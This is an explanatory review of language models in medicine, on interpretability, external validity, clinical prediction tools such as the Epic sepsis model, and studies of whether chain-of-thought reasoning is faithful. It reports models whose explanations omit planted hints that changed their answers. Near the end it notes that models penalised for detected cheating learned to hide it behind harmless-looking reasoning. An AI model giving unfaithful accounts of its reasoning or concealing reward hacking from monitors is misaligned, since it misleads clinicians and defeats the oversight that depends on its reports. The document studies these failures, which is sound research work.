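# Large language models in clinical and medical research: the limits of interpretability and external validity

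## Clinical language models, interpretability and external validity explained

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment, and then to answer questions and follow instructions. Patients, clinicians and medical researchers all use such models, and the best score near the top of medical licensing exams. Two problems limit what those scores show. One is interpretability, because people who rely on an answer usually cannot find out what in the model produced it. The other is external validity, because a score from one set of questions, patients or hospitals may not hold for another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, lists both among the technical reasons why general-purpose AI is hard to manage. It says that the inner workings of models remain poorly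 understood and that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

### How a language model produces an answer

The model takes in text as a string of word fragments and turns each fragment into a list of numbers. These numbers pass through many layers of small arithmetic units, called neurons. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. A mechanism called attention gives more influence to the relevant parts of the text, so that "penicillin" at the end of a referral letter can draw on "allergic" near its start. At the end of the calculation stands a probability for every fragment that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the whole calculation again. For a question $q$ and an answer made of fragments $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the probability of the full answer is the product of these steps:

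$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid q, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

A language model usually picks each word partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) therefore advise evaluators to run each case several times.

The weights come from training, so nobody has to write down medical rules. Developers first feed the model a very large amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model predicts badly. They then train it on examples of good answers, and finally reward outputs that people prefer or, in subjects such as mathematics, outputs that a program can verify.

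A reasoning model is a language model that developers have also trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The model uses the steps it has already written to predict the next one, so it can break a hard problem into smaller ones, though this takes more computing. Given a patient with chest pain, such a model might list the findings, compare three diagnoses and reject two before it names one. The chain of thought looks like a doctor thinking aloud, but rewarding the model for correct or well-liked answers does not guarantee that this text records what actually produced the answer.

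Nobody can learn how a language model reaches an answer simply by reading its weights. A doctor can read the rule "no amoxicillin for patients with a penicillin allergy", but no line in a language model contains that rule. The model has billions of unnamed weights, and a single weight can take part in calculations on unrelated subjects. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies a model learns "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Hospitals can usually see even less than developers, since many leading models are proprietary and their weights are secret. According to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), scale and secrecy together make it nearly impossible to apply the older methods that trace an output back to the parts of the input that mattered.

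### Four clinical uses

In *Current applications and challenges in large language models for patient care*, Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 studies from 2022 and 2023, most of which examined models that are now old. The model served as a medical chatbot in 84 of the studies and rewrote radiology reports in simpler language in two.

Models also support clinicians, for example by listing possible diagnoses for a case that a doctor describes. Hospitals can use them to search a patient's health records and flag notes that document a given condition. Models also produce data for medical studies. For example, they can help decide whom a trial includes by checking patient records against its entry criteria, which McKinney and colleagues report is already happening. An error there can end up in a published result, though it doesn't directly affect any single patient.

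Most research on these uses counts wrong answers. Of the 89 studies Busch and colleagues reviewed, 78 reported incorrect output as a limitation and only 12 reported the "black box" problem. *A systematic review of the limitations of large language models* by Khosravi, Zamaninasab and colleagues (2026) found that five of 81 studies raised lack of transparency and six raised lack of validation in real settings. The imbalance may exist because wrong answers are easy to count. But an accuracy score measures only a model's conclusion. The review *Critique of impure reason* distinguishes the conclusion from the reasoning behind it, and finds that few studies of medical models examine the reasoning.

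### Interpretability, faithfulness and plausibility

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can find out what in a model produced a given output. An explanation is an account of why the model gave that output. The model may generate the account itself, or a researcher may derive it with another tool.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) assesses explanations by two properties. Faithfulness is how closely a stated explanation matches what produced the answer, whether or not the answer is correct. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Plausibility therefore depends on the reader. For example, technical vocabulary may convince a layperson even when a doctor would see a flaw in the argument.

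An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Researchers at Anthropic had Claude add 36 and 59 and traced the calculation inside the model. One path estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The answer was right and the explanation was plausible, but it did not match the calculation they had traced. A wrong answer can also come with a faithful explanation, which is useful because a reader can see where the mistake came in.

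### The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

The best-known medical case for interpretability is older than language models. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The usual measure for such predictions is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. On one dataset, a neural network reached 0.86 and logistic regression, a simple method that weights each patient characteristic and adds up the results, reached 0.77, but the project team still chose logistic regression.

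Their reason came from another model, which learned readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than others. Without that care, their risk would have been much higher.

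The team assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed this, for instance by retraining without asthmatic patients or by dropping asthma from the inputs, but they could not find out what else needed fixing. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, for example, the network might also rate pregnancy as protective. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could find its weight for asthma and change it.

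Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 characteristics for each, and fitted a more flexible model that people can still read:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $y$ is death, the $x_j$ are the patient's characteristics, $\beta_0$ is a constant and $g$ is a fixed function that puts the probability on a scale where effects add up. A doctor can view each $f_j$ as a curve and each $f_{ij}$ as a heat map for a pair of characteristics. The model had 56 such terms and an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and than random forests, a much less readable method (0.846). Readability did not reduce accuracy here, but a table of 46 known characteristics is a far easier case than free text.

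The new model showed the asthma pattern again. It also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was again the cause. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the work, adds heart disease and says the researchers believe the 1990s network had also learned the chest pain and heart disease patterns without anyone noticing. The team had worried about hidden faults of this kind, but nobody could read the network to confirm these.

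More ordinary accuracy testing would not have exposed the mistake, because asthmatic patients in the data really did survive more often. A test on further patients from the same hospitals would have counted the network's predictions as accurate. The harm would have begun when a hospital used the score to decide whom to send home, because asthmatic patients would then have lost the care that had made the score accurate.

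### Internal and external validity

Internal validity is the degree to which a study's result is correct for the cases it examined and arose for the reason the researchers think it did. If the test questions were in a model's training data, the model can score well by reproducing memorized answers, and the study then lacks internal validity as a test of medical skill. External validity is the degree to which the result holds for people, places, times and uses outside the study. The pneumonia network's figure of 0.86 may have been sound for the patients in the dataset, but it did not show what would happen once the network influenced patients' care.

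Researchers check part of this by external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from a site, population or period not used to build it. A test can differ from actual use in at least five ways.

- The questions. Test cases are often textbook presentations at a single point in time, while real illness is frequently equivocal and unfolds over days.
- The patients. They may be older or sicker than those in the test, or speak another language. In the review by Busch and colleagues, 88 of 89 studies tested models in English and only two in Arabic.
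- The site. Hospitals differ in which tests they order, how quickly the laboratory answers and how they code a diagnosis.
- The user. A researcher enters a complete and tidy case. A worried parent may leave out the detail that matters, and some of the studies that Khosravi and colleagues reviewed found that models could not ask clarifying questions.
- The date. Treatment changes, and so do the models. McKinney and colleagues advise evaluators to test a locked version, since a product that its developer keeps updating may no longer be the one in the study.

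### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records at more than half of US hospitals and health systems, built a model that recalculates each inpatient's risk of sepsis several times an hour. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, for which Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of it on close to 40,000 hospitalisations and found an AUC of 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five. A flagged patient had a 12% chance of having or developing sepsis during the stay, so clinicians would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case.

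Singh attributed the gap mainly to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had counted whatever hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example with antibiotics or laboratory orders. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US health agencies and left out scores that came after a clinician had already acted. This changed the reference standard, which is the judgement or measurement that researchers treat as the truth when they score a model. Singh objected that Epic's definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to hospitals and patients, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

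Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then examined how the model's performance depended on when in a hospital stay it made its predictions. They cut off the predictions at different points in 77,582 hospitalisations at the same centre, 4.9% of which involved sepsis.

| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
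|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance when it made predictions before clinicians had ordered blood cultures, antibiotics, fluids or a lactate test. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, the study's senior researcher, said she suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis". A blood culture order predicts sepsis because the doctor who placed it already suspects sepsis. Early predictions also rely on less data, which may explain part of the drop in performance. Either way, even an accurate alert is of little use if the doctor already suspects sepsis.

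Michigan was one site, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across external tests, so at least one matched the top of Epic's range. A study of nine hospitals, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

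Epic has since replaced the model with a second version that hospitals can adjust to their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, similar to or better than Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. It fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. This is good evidence that a model can perform well outside its developer's tests, but the sites needed different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's threshold. All four systems had also tuned the model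 locally beforehand, so the study does not show how it performs without local tuning.

### How the two limits connect

In both cases, people who knew what drove the predictions could have foreseen where the model would fail. Anyone who knew that the pneumonia network treated asthma as protective could have foreseen trouble in using it to decide which patients to send home. A model that relies on doctors' orders will do badly before doctors have ordered anything, and this can be predicted without data from 77,582 hospitalisations.

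The first Epic model was a logistic regression, one of the most readable types of model, but it was proprietary. In practice, interpretability depends on who is allowed to inspect a model as well as on its mathematics, and many language models are both closed to outside inspection and mathematically hard to interpret.

A model that nobody can interpret may still be worth using in medicine, just as doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism is not fully understood because trials show that they work. Unlike a drug, however, a model may differ between hospitals and be revised after it is tested. The evidence for an opaque model covers only the conditions of the test, and without knowledge of the mechanism there is little basis for extending it to others, so each new use needs its own test. Interpretability would help show which tests to run first, but it would not remove the need for testing.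 A hospital that knows which inputs matter, for example, still has to test where to set its alert threshold.

The tests needed for a sepsis score can at least be counted, because the score takes one kind of input, produces one number, and is used in a finite list of hospitals. Because a language model accepts any text from anyone, a hospital that has checked how well a model flags diagnoses in clinic notes has learned very little about what the same model will tell a patient who asks about chest pain.

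## Whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer

Reading a language model's chain of thought would be the easiest way to find out how it reached an answer, since it requires no access to the weights and no technical training. Medical researchers already rely on it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, sorted 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought by what each assumed about it. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 (40%) based their method or their safety argument on the assumption that the written reasoning reflects the model's actual computation, compared with 21.7% of all 1,000 papers.

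Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it shows how the model reached its answer, without examining the model's internals. They change something in the question or the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Few have done so in medicine. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) reviewed the available ways of scoring clinical reasoning and called faithfulness the weakest dimension. They identified one clinical study that removed material to see whether it had caused the answer, and that study used multiple-choice questions.

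### How the doubt arose

The medical work follows the pattern of three studies of general-purpose models, which Barez and colleagues summarise. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice prompts in which the correct answer to every example question was in the same position, such as B. The models often picked B on new questions where it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the position and gave other reasons.

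*Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut a model's chain of thought short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it, and then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer however a step is changed, that step probably did little to produce it.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues added hints about the answer to general-knowledge and science questions and gave them to reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

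### Removing the evidence that a model cites

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to medicine. They tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions drawn at random from the test set of MedQA, a widely used collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. These models were the newest public versions at the time, but each company has since released stronger ones.

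For the first probe, each model had to answer in at most five steps and support each step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with the word "REDACTED" and asked the question again. One question describes a six-month-old boy with recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and large vacuoles in his white blood cells. The correct diagnosis is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder. The model's three steps cited the infections, the skin and hair, and the vacuoles, so the researchers asked the question three more times, each time with a different step's quotation redacted.

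Four measures summarise the results. For question $i$, let $T_i$ be the number of steps, $c_i$ the number of removals that change the answer, $w_i$ the number that leave a wrong answer and $r_i$ the number that leave a right one.

- Causal density is the average of $c_i/T_i$ over all questions.
- The damage rate is the average of $w_i/T_i$ over the questions that the model first got right.
- The rescue rate is the average of $r_i/T_i$ over the questions that it first got wrong.
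- Net flip is the damage rate minus the rescue rate.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, with four reasoning steps each, and gets nine right. We then remove each step in turn. For four of the nine correct answers, one of the four removals makes the answer wrong. For the one wrong answer, one of the four removals corrects it. Five of the 40 removals change an answer, so causal density is 0.125. The damage rate is $(4 \times 0.25)/9 = 0.11$, the rescue rate is 0.25, and net flip (damage minus rescue) is −0.14.

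| Model | Right at first | Right after removals | Causal density | Damage | Rescue | Net flip (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.31 | −0.28 (−0.54 to −0.02) |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 78% | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.14 | −0.04 (−0.16 to 0.09) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 84% | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.22 | −0.16 (−0.40 to 0.07) |

Removing steps from a model's written reasoning changed its answer only about one time in ten. Net flip was negative for all three models, and Afolabi and colleagues concluded that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them. They also concluded that the stated reasons often did not drive the answers. The published net flips differ by a few hundredths from the difference between the two published rates.

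The claim about improvement does not follow from these numbers. In the worked example net flip is negative, yet the removals spoiled four answers and rescued one. The two rates have different denominators, and the model got far more questions right than wrong. If $p$ is the share right at first, $D$ the damage rate and $R$ the rescue rate, the share right after a removal is

$$p(1 - D) + (1 - p)R$$

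Accuracy fell for all three models. Per 100 questions, removals changed about 4.6 of ChatGPT's answers from right to wrong ($0.92 \times 0.05$) and about 2.5 from wrong to right ($0.08 \times 0.31$). The article's text reports a one-point fall for Claude, but its table reports eight points, which matches the damage and rescue rates.

The rescue rates also rest on just eight questions for ChatGPT, 14 for Claude and 11 for Gemini. Only ChatGPT's interval for net flip excludes zero. Some rescues may be luck, because answers vary between runs and a model that missed a borderline question might get it right the second time with nothing removed. The study reports no reruns of unchanged questions as a comparison.

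The low causal density is a firmer result, but faithful reasoning could also produce it, because exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis. A doctor who had truthfully listed the boy's infections, silver hair and vacuoles would still diagnose Chediak-Higashi syndrome with any one of them hidden. In this case, the clue was still there after the researchers removed "recurrent bacterial infections", because the next sentence said that the boy had been in hospital several times with "his bacterial infections". If an answer stays the same after one clue is removed, it may be based on the others, and only removing several at once would distinguish that from reasoning made up afterwards. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that single removals miss such combinations, and that the "REDACTED" marker may itself have affected the models. They call a negative net flip "likely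 evidence of unfaithfulness, but not definitive proof", but even this seems too strong for Claude and Gemini.

### Answer positions and planted hints

The second probe repeated Turpin's experiment on the same 100 questions. Each prompt began with three solved examples whose answer was always B. When the right answer to the next question was not B, the models wrongly chose B only 1–2% of the time, and all three models scored slightly higher than without the pattern. No explanation mentioned the position of the answers, but the pattern had hardly any influence on the models' choices. Newer models may resist this bias better, or MedQA questions may be too easy for them to need the cue.

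The third probe gave much clearer results. The researchers added a line to the question saying that a particular option was correct, and asked the models for two to four sentences of reasoning and an answer. When the line named the right option, the models chose it 99–100% of the time. The table shows the results when the line named a wrong option.

| Model | Right with no hint | Right with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Explanation mentioned the hint |
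|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Redundant clues cannot explain this result, because the models had answered about nine in ten of these questions correctly before a one-line hint reversed most of those answers. ChatGPT and Gemini then gave medical reasons for the wrong option, but their explanations omitted the hint that had changed the answer. The software used to detect mentions of the hint searched for phrases such as "based on the hint" and could have missed subtler ones, though manual spot checks agreed with its results.

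Claude's explanations were more open, but this did not make its answers safer. It followed the wrong hint in 80% of cases, whether or not it mentioned the hint. When the hint was right, the software found no mention of it.

A flat statement that option B is correct is an unusually strong cue, and developers train these models to do as users say. Real cases contain weaker cues, such as a referral letter with a mistaken diagnosis or a patient who is sure the pain is only heartburn. The study did not test these weaker cues. It also examined short explanations written on request, and the longer reasoning that some models produce before they reply may mention more of what influenced the answer.

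### Changing a clinical detail

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested whether the written reasoning of 14 models reflected changes to the case. They edited clinically meaningful details in four sets of medical questions, for example by changing "mild" to "severe", negating a finding, or changing the patient's age or sex. They then checked whether the new reasoning mentioned the new detail and whether the answer changed. In 72.9% of cases, the reasoning did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same.

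The researchers changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. A small Llama model still chose acetazolamide, and its written reasoning still discussed acute mountain sickness, which the question no longer mentioned.

Keeping the original answer after a question was edited was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. An explanation can also reasonably leave out the new detail, such as a patient's age when age makes no difference. The 72.9% therefore includes reasoning that was merely brief as well as reasoning that ignored the case.

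Xu and colleagues found that accuracy barely changed when they corrupted a model's reasoning and let it continue from there. Accuracy also did not fall when they asked for an answer with no reasoning, so the models did not need the written steps on these questions. However, most of the 14 models were small open ones, and the researchers could not see the reasoning of the three commercial models.

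A study of medical images found the opposite. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, two models that answer questions about scans. They changed a single clinical detail in a model's own reasoning, such as moving a mass from the right lung to the left, and checked whether the model's answer changed to the one the edited text implied.

The result depended on how the edited reasoning was presented. When it replaced the model's own reasoning, the answer followed it in 73.5% of eligible cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma. When the same text was presented as outside evidence, the figures were 33.3% and 55.9%. A test that presents the reasoning as outside evidence can therefore understate its influence on the answer.

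Both studies may be right. A model that can answer an exam question directly gains little from writing out steps, but when a model first describes a scan, its final answer can draw on the findings in that description. Neither study shows how the largest current models behave on a full patient record.

### False evidence in the prompt

Models that support clinicians often work from documents that another program has retrieved, such as trial reports. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested how models respond when those documents are absurd. Their title uses "faithfulness" to mean sticking to the evidence supplied, which differs from its meaning in this section.

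The researchers started from 203 questions based on Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of clinical trials. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another, and comes with the relevant trial reports. Throughout the question and the reports, the researchers replaced the treatment with an invented word, a real but unsuitable drug, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a dangerous substance such as heroin or mustard gas. They gave the resulting 809 cases to nine models, which could always answer "uncertain".

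Without trial reports attached, the models chose "uncertain" more often for the false treatments, but with the reports attached, they answered much as they had for the real treatment. Even when the models were prompted to be sceptical, each model's share of "uncertain" answers rose by less than 13 percentage points on average.

The written reasoning seldom included a warning. When the prompt included the false reports, up to 80% of responses about toxic substances showed no sign that anything was wrong. One response about a ladder explained how to compare the ladder group with the control group. Another suggested that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material. Explicit objections were rare, although one response said that cocaine would not form part of HIV treatment and questioned the article. Another language model classified the responses, and its labels matched those of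 human readers for 90% of a sample of 70.

Some of this behaviour is defensible, because the questions ask what the given studies show, and a reader can report a trial's result without believing it. An invented drug name is no reason for suspicion either, since real ones often look invented. But any clinician would comment when summarising a trial of mustard gas, and Mo and colleagues do not say when a model should do the same.

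The reasoning in these cases may have been faithful, because it described an answer drawn from the trial reports, and adding the reports did change the answers. Faithful reasoning can still be dangerous if its premises are false, so someone has to check the premises separately. The SIM card response shows how reading the text can help, because a clinician would notice a strained reinterpretation.

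### When reasoning lowers accuracy

Asking a model to write out its reasoning can also change how well it performs. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, using text from health records, case reports and online consultations. Each model did every task twice, once told to give only the answer and once told to work step by step. Of the 95 models, 82 scored lower when they worked step by step.

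The best models lost little, with Gemini 2.5 Flash falling from 44.8 to 43.3 on a 100-point scale and GPT-4o from 44.2 to 40.7. Weaker models tended to lose more. None of the 13 models that improved gained more than 2.2 points. Losses grew with the length of the reasoning, rising for GPT-4o from about 5% on the cases with the shortest reasoning to about 15% on those with the longest. Cases with longer reasoning are often harder, but answer-only scores on the same cases fell much less.

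Wu and colleagues then had another model look for errors in the reasoning on three difficult health-record tasks. It found unsupported claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's responses and in 23–28% of those from three open models. A clinician who reviewed a sample noticed that models sometimes treated a patient's past illness as a current one. Numbers and abbreviations, such as "plt" for platelet count, appeared more often in reasoning that ended in a wrong answer.

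A similar loss appears on exam-style questions. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), step-by-step prompting changed 750 of MedGemma's 4,183 answers from right to wrong and 512 from wrong to right, a net loss of 5.7 percentage points in accuracy. In a case of organophosphate poisoning, the model correctly named atropine as the antidote but kept reasoning and chose neostigmine, which would have made the patient worse. The later reasoning seems to have affected the final answer in this case.

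These losses do not mean that reasoning itself is harmful. Many of Wu and colleagues' tasks involve finding or labelling information in a note, which may not need several steps. They also tested reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which probably reasoned somewhat even when told to give only the answer. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), turning on extended reasoning raised accuracy on health-record questions by 9.1 percentage points, but this was only two more correct answers.

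Some apparent losses in accuracy from reasoning first come from the way researchers collect answers. In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026) tested a model on 217 pairs of maternal and child health cases and counted a pair only if both diagnoses were right. The model scored 53.5% when it answered directly and 45.2% when it reasoned first, with unfinished answers counted as mistakes. But when it reasoned first, it gave no usable answer in 94 of the 434 cases, mostly because it reached the length limit. When the researchers made it finish, the score rose to 63.6%, well above the score for direct answering.

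A hospital that turns on step-by-step reasoning to make a tool more transparent may therefore change the tool's error rate. It needs to retest accuracy in that mode, with an output limit high enough for the model to finish.

### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) sets four conditions for written reasoning to count as a faithful explanation. The steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning and not on something else, the reasoning must include every critical cause of the answer, and it must be sound by the standards of the field. Barez and colleagues apply the last condition less strictly because a model can itself reason badly.

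A language model's written reasoning may not reliably show how it reached its answer. The model carries out many calculations in parallel, but text goes one word at a time, so a written account can follow at most part of what happened. A model may also reach the same answer in several ways at once. Asked for the square root of 144, it might both recall the answer and calculate it, then describe only the calculation. If so, deleting the calculation from the written reasoning would not change the answer, because the model could still recall it.

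Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test, which marks a model's reasoning as unfaithful whenever it omits a hint that changed the answer. They argue that an omission may only make the account incomplete, since any short summary of a large calculation leaves things out. They reproduced the usual result with three small open models on general-knowledge questions, where the hint test marked at least 80% of the cases as unfaithful, and then examined those cases in other ways.

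One check replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer in more than 20% of the cases, and in one setting in 60%, so in those cases the text had been doing some work. Another check separated two routes by which a hint can act. Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the same question with a hint. Let $c$ and $c_h$ be the reasoning that the model writes for each, and $p_h$ the probability it gives to the hinted answer. Then

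$$\text{direct effect} = E[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = E[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)]$$

The indirect effect is measured by removing the hint from the question but keeping the reasoning that the model wrote when the hint was there. If the hinted answer still becomes more likely, the reasoning has carried some of the hint's influence, even though it never mentions the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for every model and question set, which counts against the view that the reasoning has no effect on the answer.

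Zaman and Srivastava also asked each question 128 times and estimated how likely it was that at least one of several responses would mention the hint. With 16 responses, the probability of mentioning the professor's opinion was nearly 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. Extra responses made little difference in these small models when the hint was hidden in the formatting. A language model judged whether each response mentioned the hint, but it was inaccurate. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The researchers got the same findings when they repeated two of their other tests on cases with no hint words, but the result for repeated responses still depends on this judge's labels.

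The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all written reasoning is faithful. Barez and colleagues accept that it need not describe every internal calculation, and they cite the reply and concede that hint tests can overstate the problem. The two groups still disagree about whether an omitted hint is a minor detail or a critical cause.

In a clinic, the distinction between an "unfaithful" and an "incomplete" explanation seems to matter little. If a mistaken remark in a referral letter changed the diagnosis, the doctor needs to know, whichever term describes an explanation that omits it. Mentioning the remark in one of 16 responses is little help to a doctor who reads only one. The reply does show that failing a hint test is poor evidence that the rest of the reasoning had no effect on the answer.

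Barez and colleagues give two reasons to hold a model's written reasoning to a higher standard than a doctor's, even though people also give reasons that are not their real ones. In critical fields, others can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, but people often use a chain of thought without any such check. Developers may also inspect a model's internal activity in ways that nobody may inspect a person's thoughts.

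### What written reasoning is still good for

A doctor can check a model's stated reasons without knowing whether they produced its answer. For example, if a model recommends a drug and cites the patient's normal kidney function, the doctor can look up the kidney results. This check can catch a false statement, but it cannot reveal an influence on the answer that the explanation leaves out.

For the same reason, a warning in the text is more informative than the absence of one. If a response includes an acknowledgement that a hint was used, or doubts about a trial of cocaine, the reader can investigate further. If no hint is mentioned, as with ChatGPT and Gemini in the hint experiment, the reader cannot rule out that one influenced the answer. Developers can also check chains of thought for misbehaviour, and Barez and colleagues describe work in which this exposed models that were cheating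 on their training tasks. But when developers penalised the misbehaviour they detected this way, models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat.

Written reasoning may be more informative on tasks that a model cannot do without it. If the model has to write down intermediate results to solve a problem, the text is part of the calculation. Medical exam questions often don't require this, since the models that Xu and colleagues tested did just as well without reasoning. The exam-based studies may therefore underestimate how much the text matters in harder work, but researchers would have to show this for each task.

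Written reasoning can also suggest what to test. If the reason given for a diagnosis is a raised troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, an evaluator can change the troponin result and run the model again. An evaluator can also change something the explanation did not mention, such as the patient's sex or the diagnosis in the referral letter. If that changes the answer, the explanation left out something that affected it. These tests do not require access to the model's weights, but they can find only the influences that evaluators think to test.

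## What inspection of a model's internal workings reveals

Looking inside a model could reveal influences on its output that no evaluator thought to test for, such as a learned link between race and violence. Researchers have begun to try this on medical models, mostly with a tool called a sparse autoencoder.

### What older methods leave unexplained

Older feature-importance methods score each part of an input by how much it mattered to the output. LIME makes many altered copies of one case, for instance by deleting words, runs the model on each copy and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Each word's weight is its importance score for that case. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It adds the parts of the input one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages over the possible orders. Twenty words have more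 than a million subsets to test, so software usually estimates the average from a sample. Attention maps highlight the words that the model's attention mechanism weights most heavily.

LIME, SHAP and attention maps rank words but do not show how the model used them. Suppose the word "cocaine" in a discharge summary raises a model's estimate that a patient will become violent. LIME or SHAP may detect the effect, but neither can show whether the model used the word as evidence of the drug's known effects or as a proxy for the patient's race. Attention maps are weaker evidence, because a word can receive a lot of attention but hardly affect the answer. SHAP might well have exposed the asthma problem in the pneumonia network, but in free text the same word can matter for many reasons.

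### Why single neurons are hard to read

One way to look inside a model is to collect the texts that most activate a single neuron and see what they have in common. This often fails because one neuron can be active for several unrelated things, such as heart valves, French verbs and dates. This property is called polysemanticity.

The usual explanation is that a model handles far more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and these patterns overlap. Few concepts come up in any one sentence, so the overlap does little harm to the model's performance, but it prevents researchers from understanding the model by reading one neuron at a time.

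### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a small number of active features. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, describe a standard version. It takes $x$, the list of $n$ numbers that represents one word fragment at one layer of the model. An encoder turns $x$ into $m$ feature activities, where $m$ is much larger than $n$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

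$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

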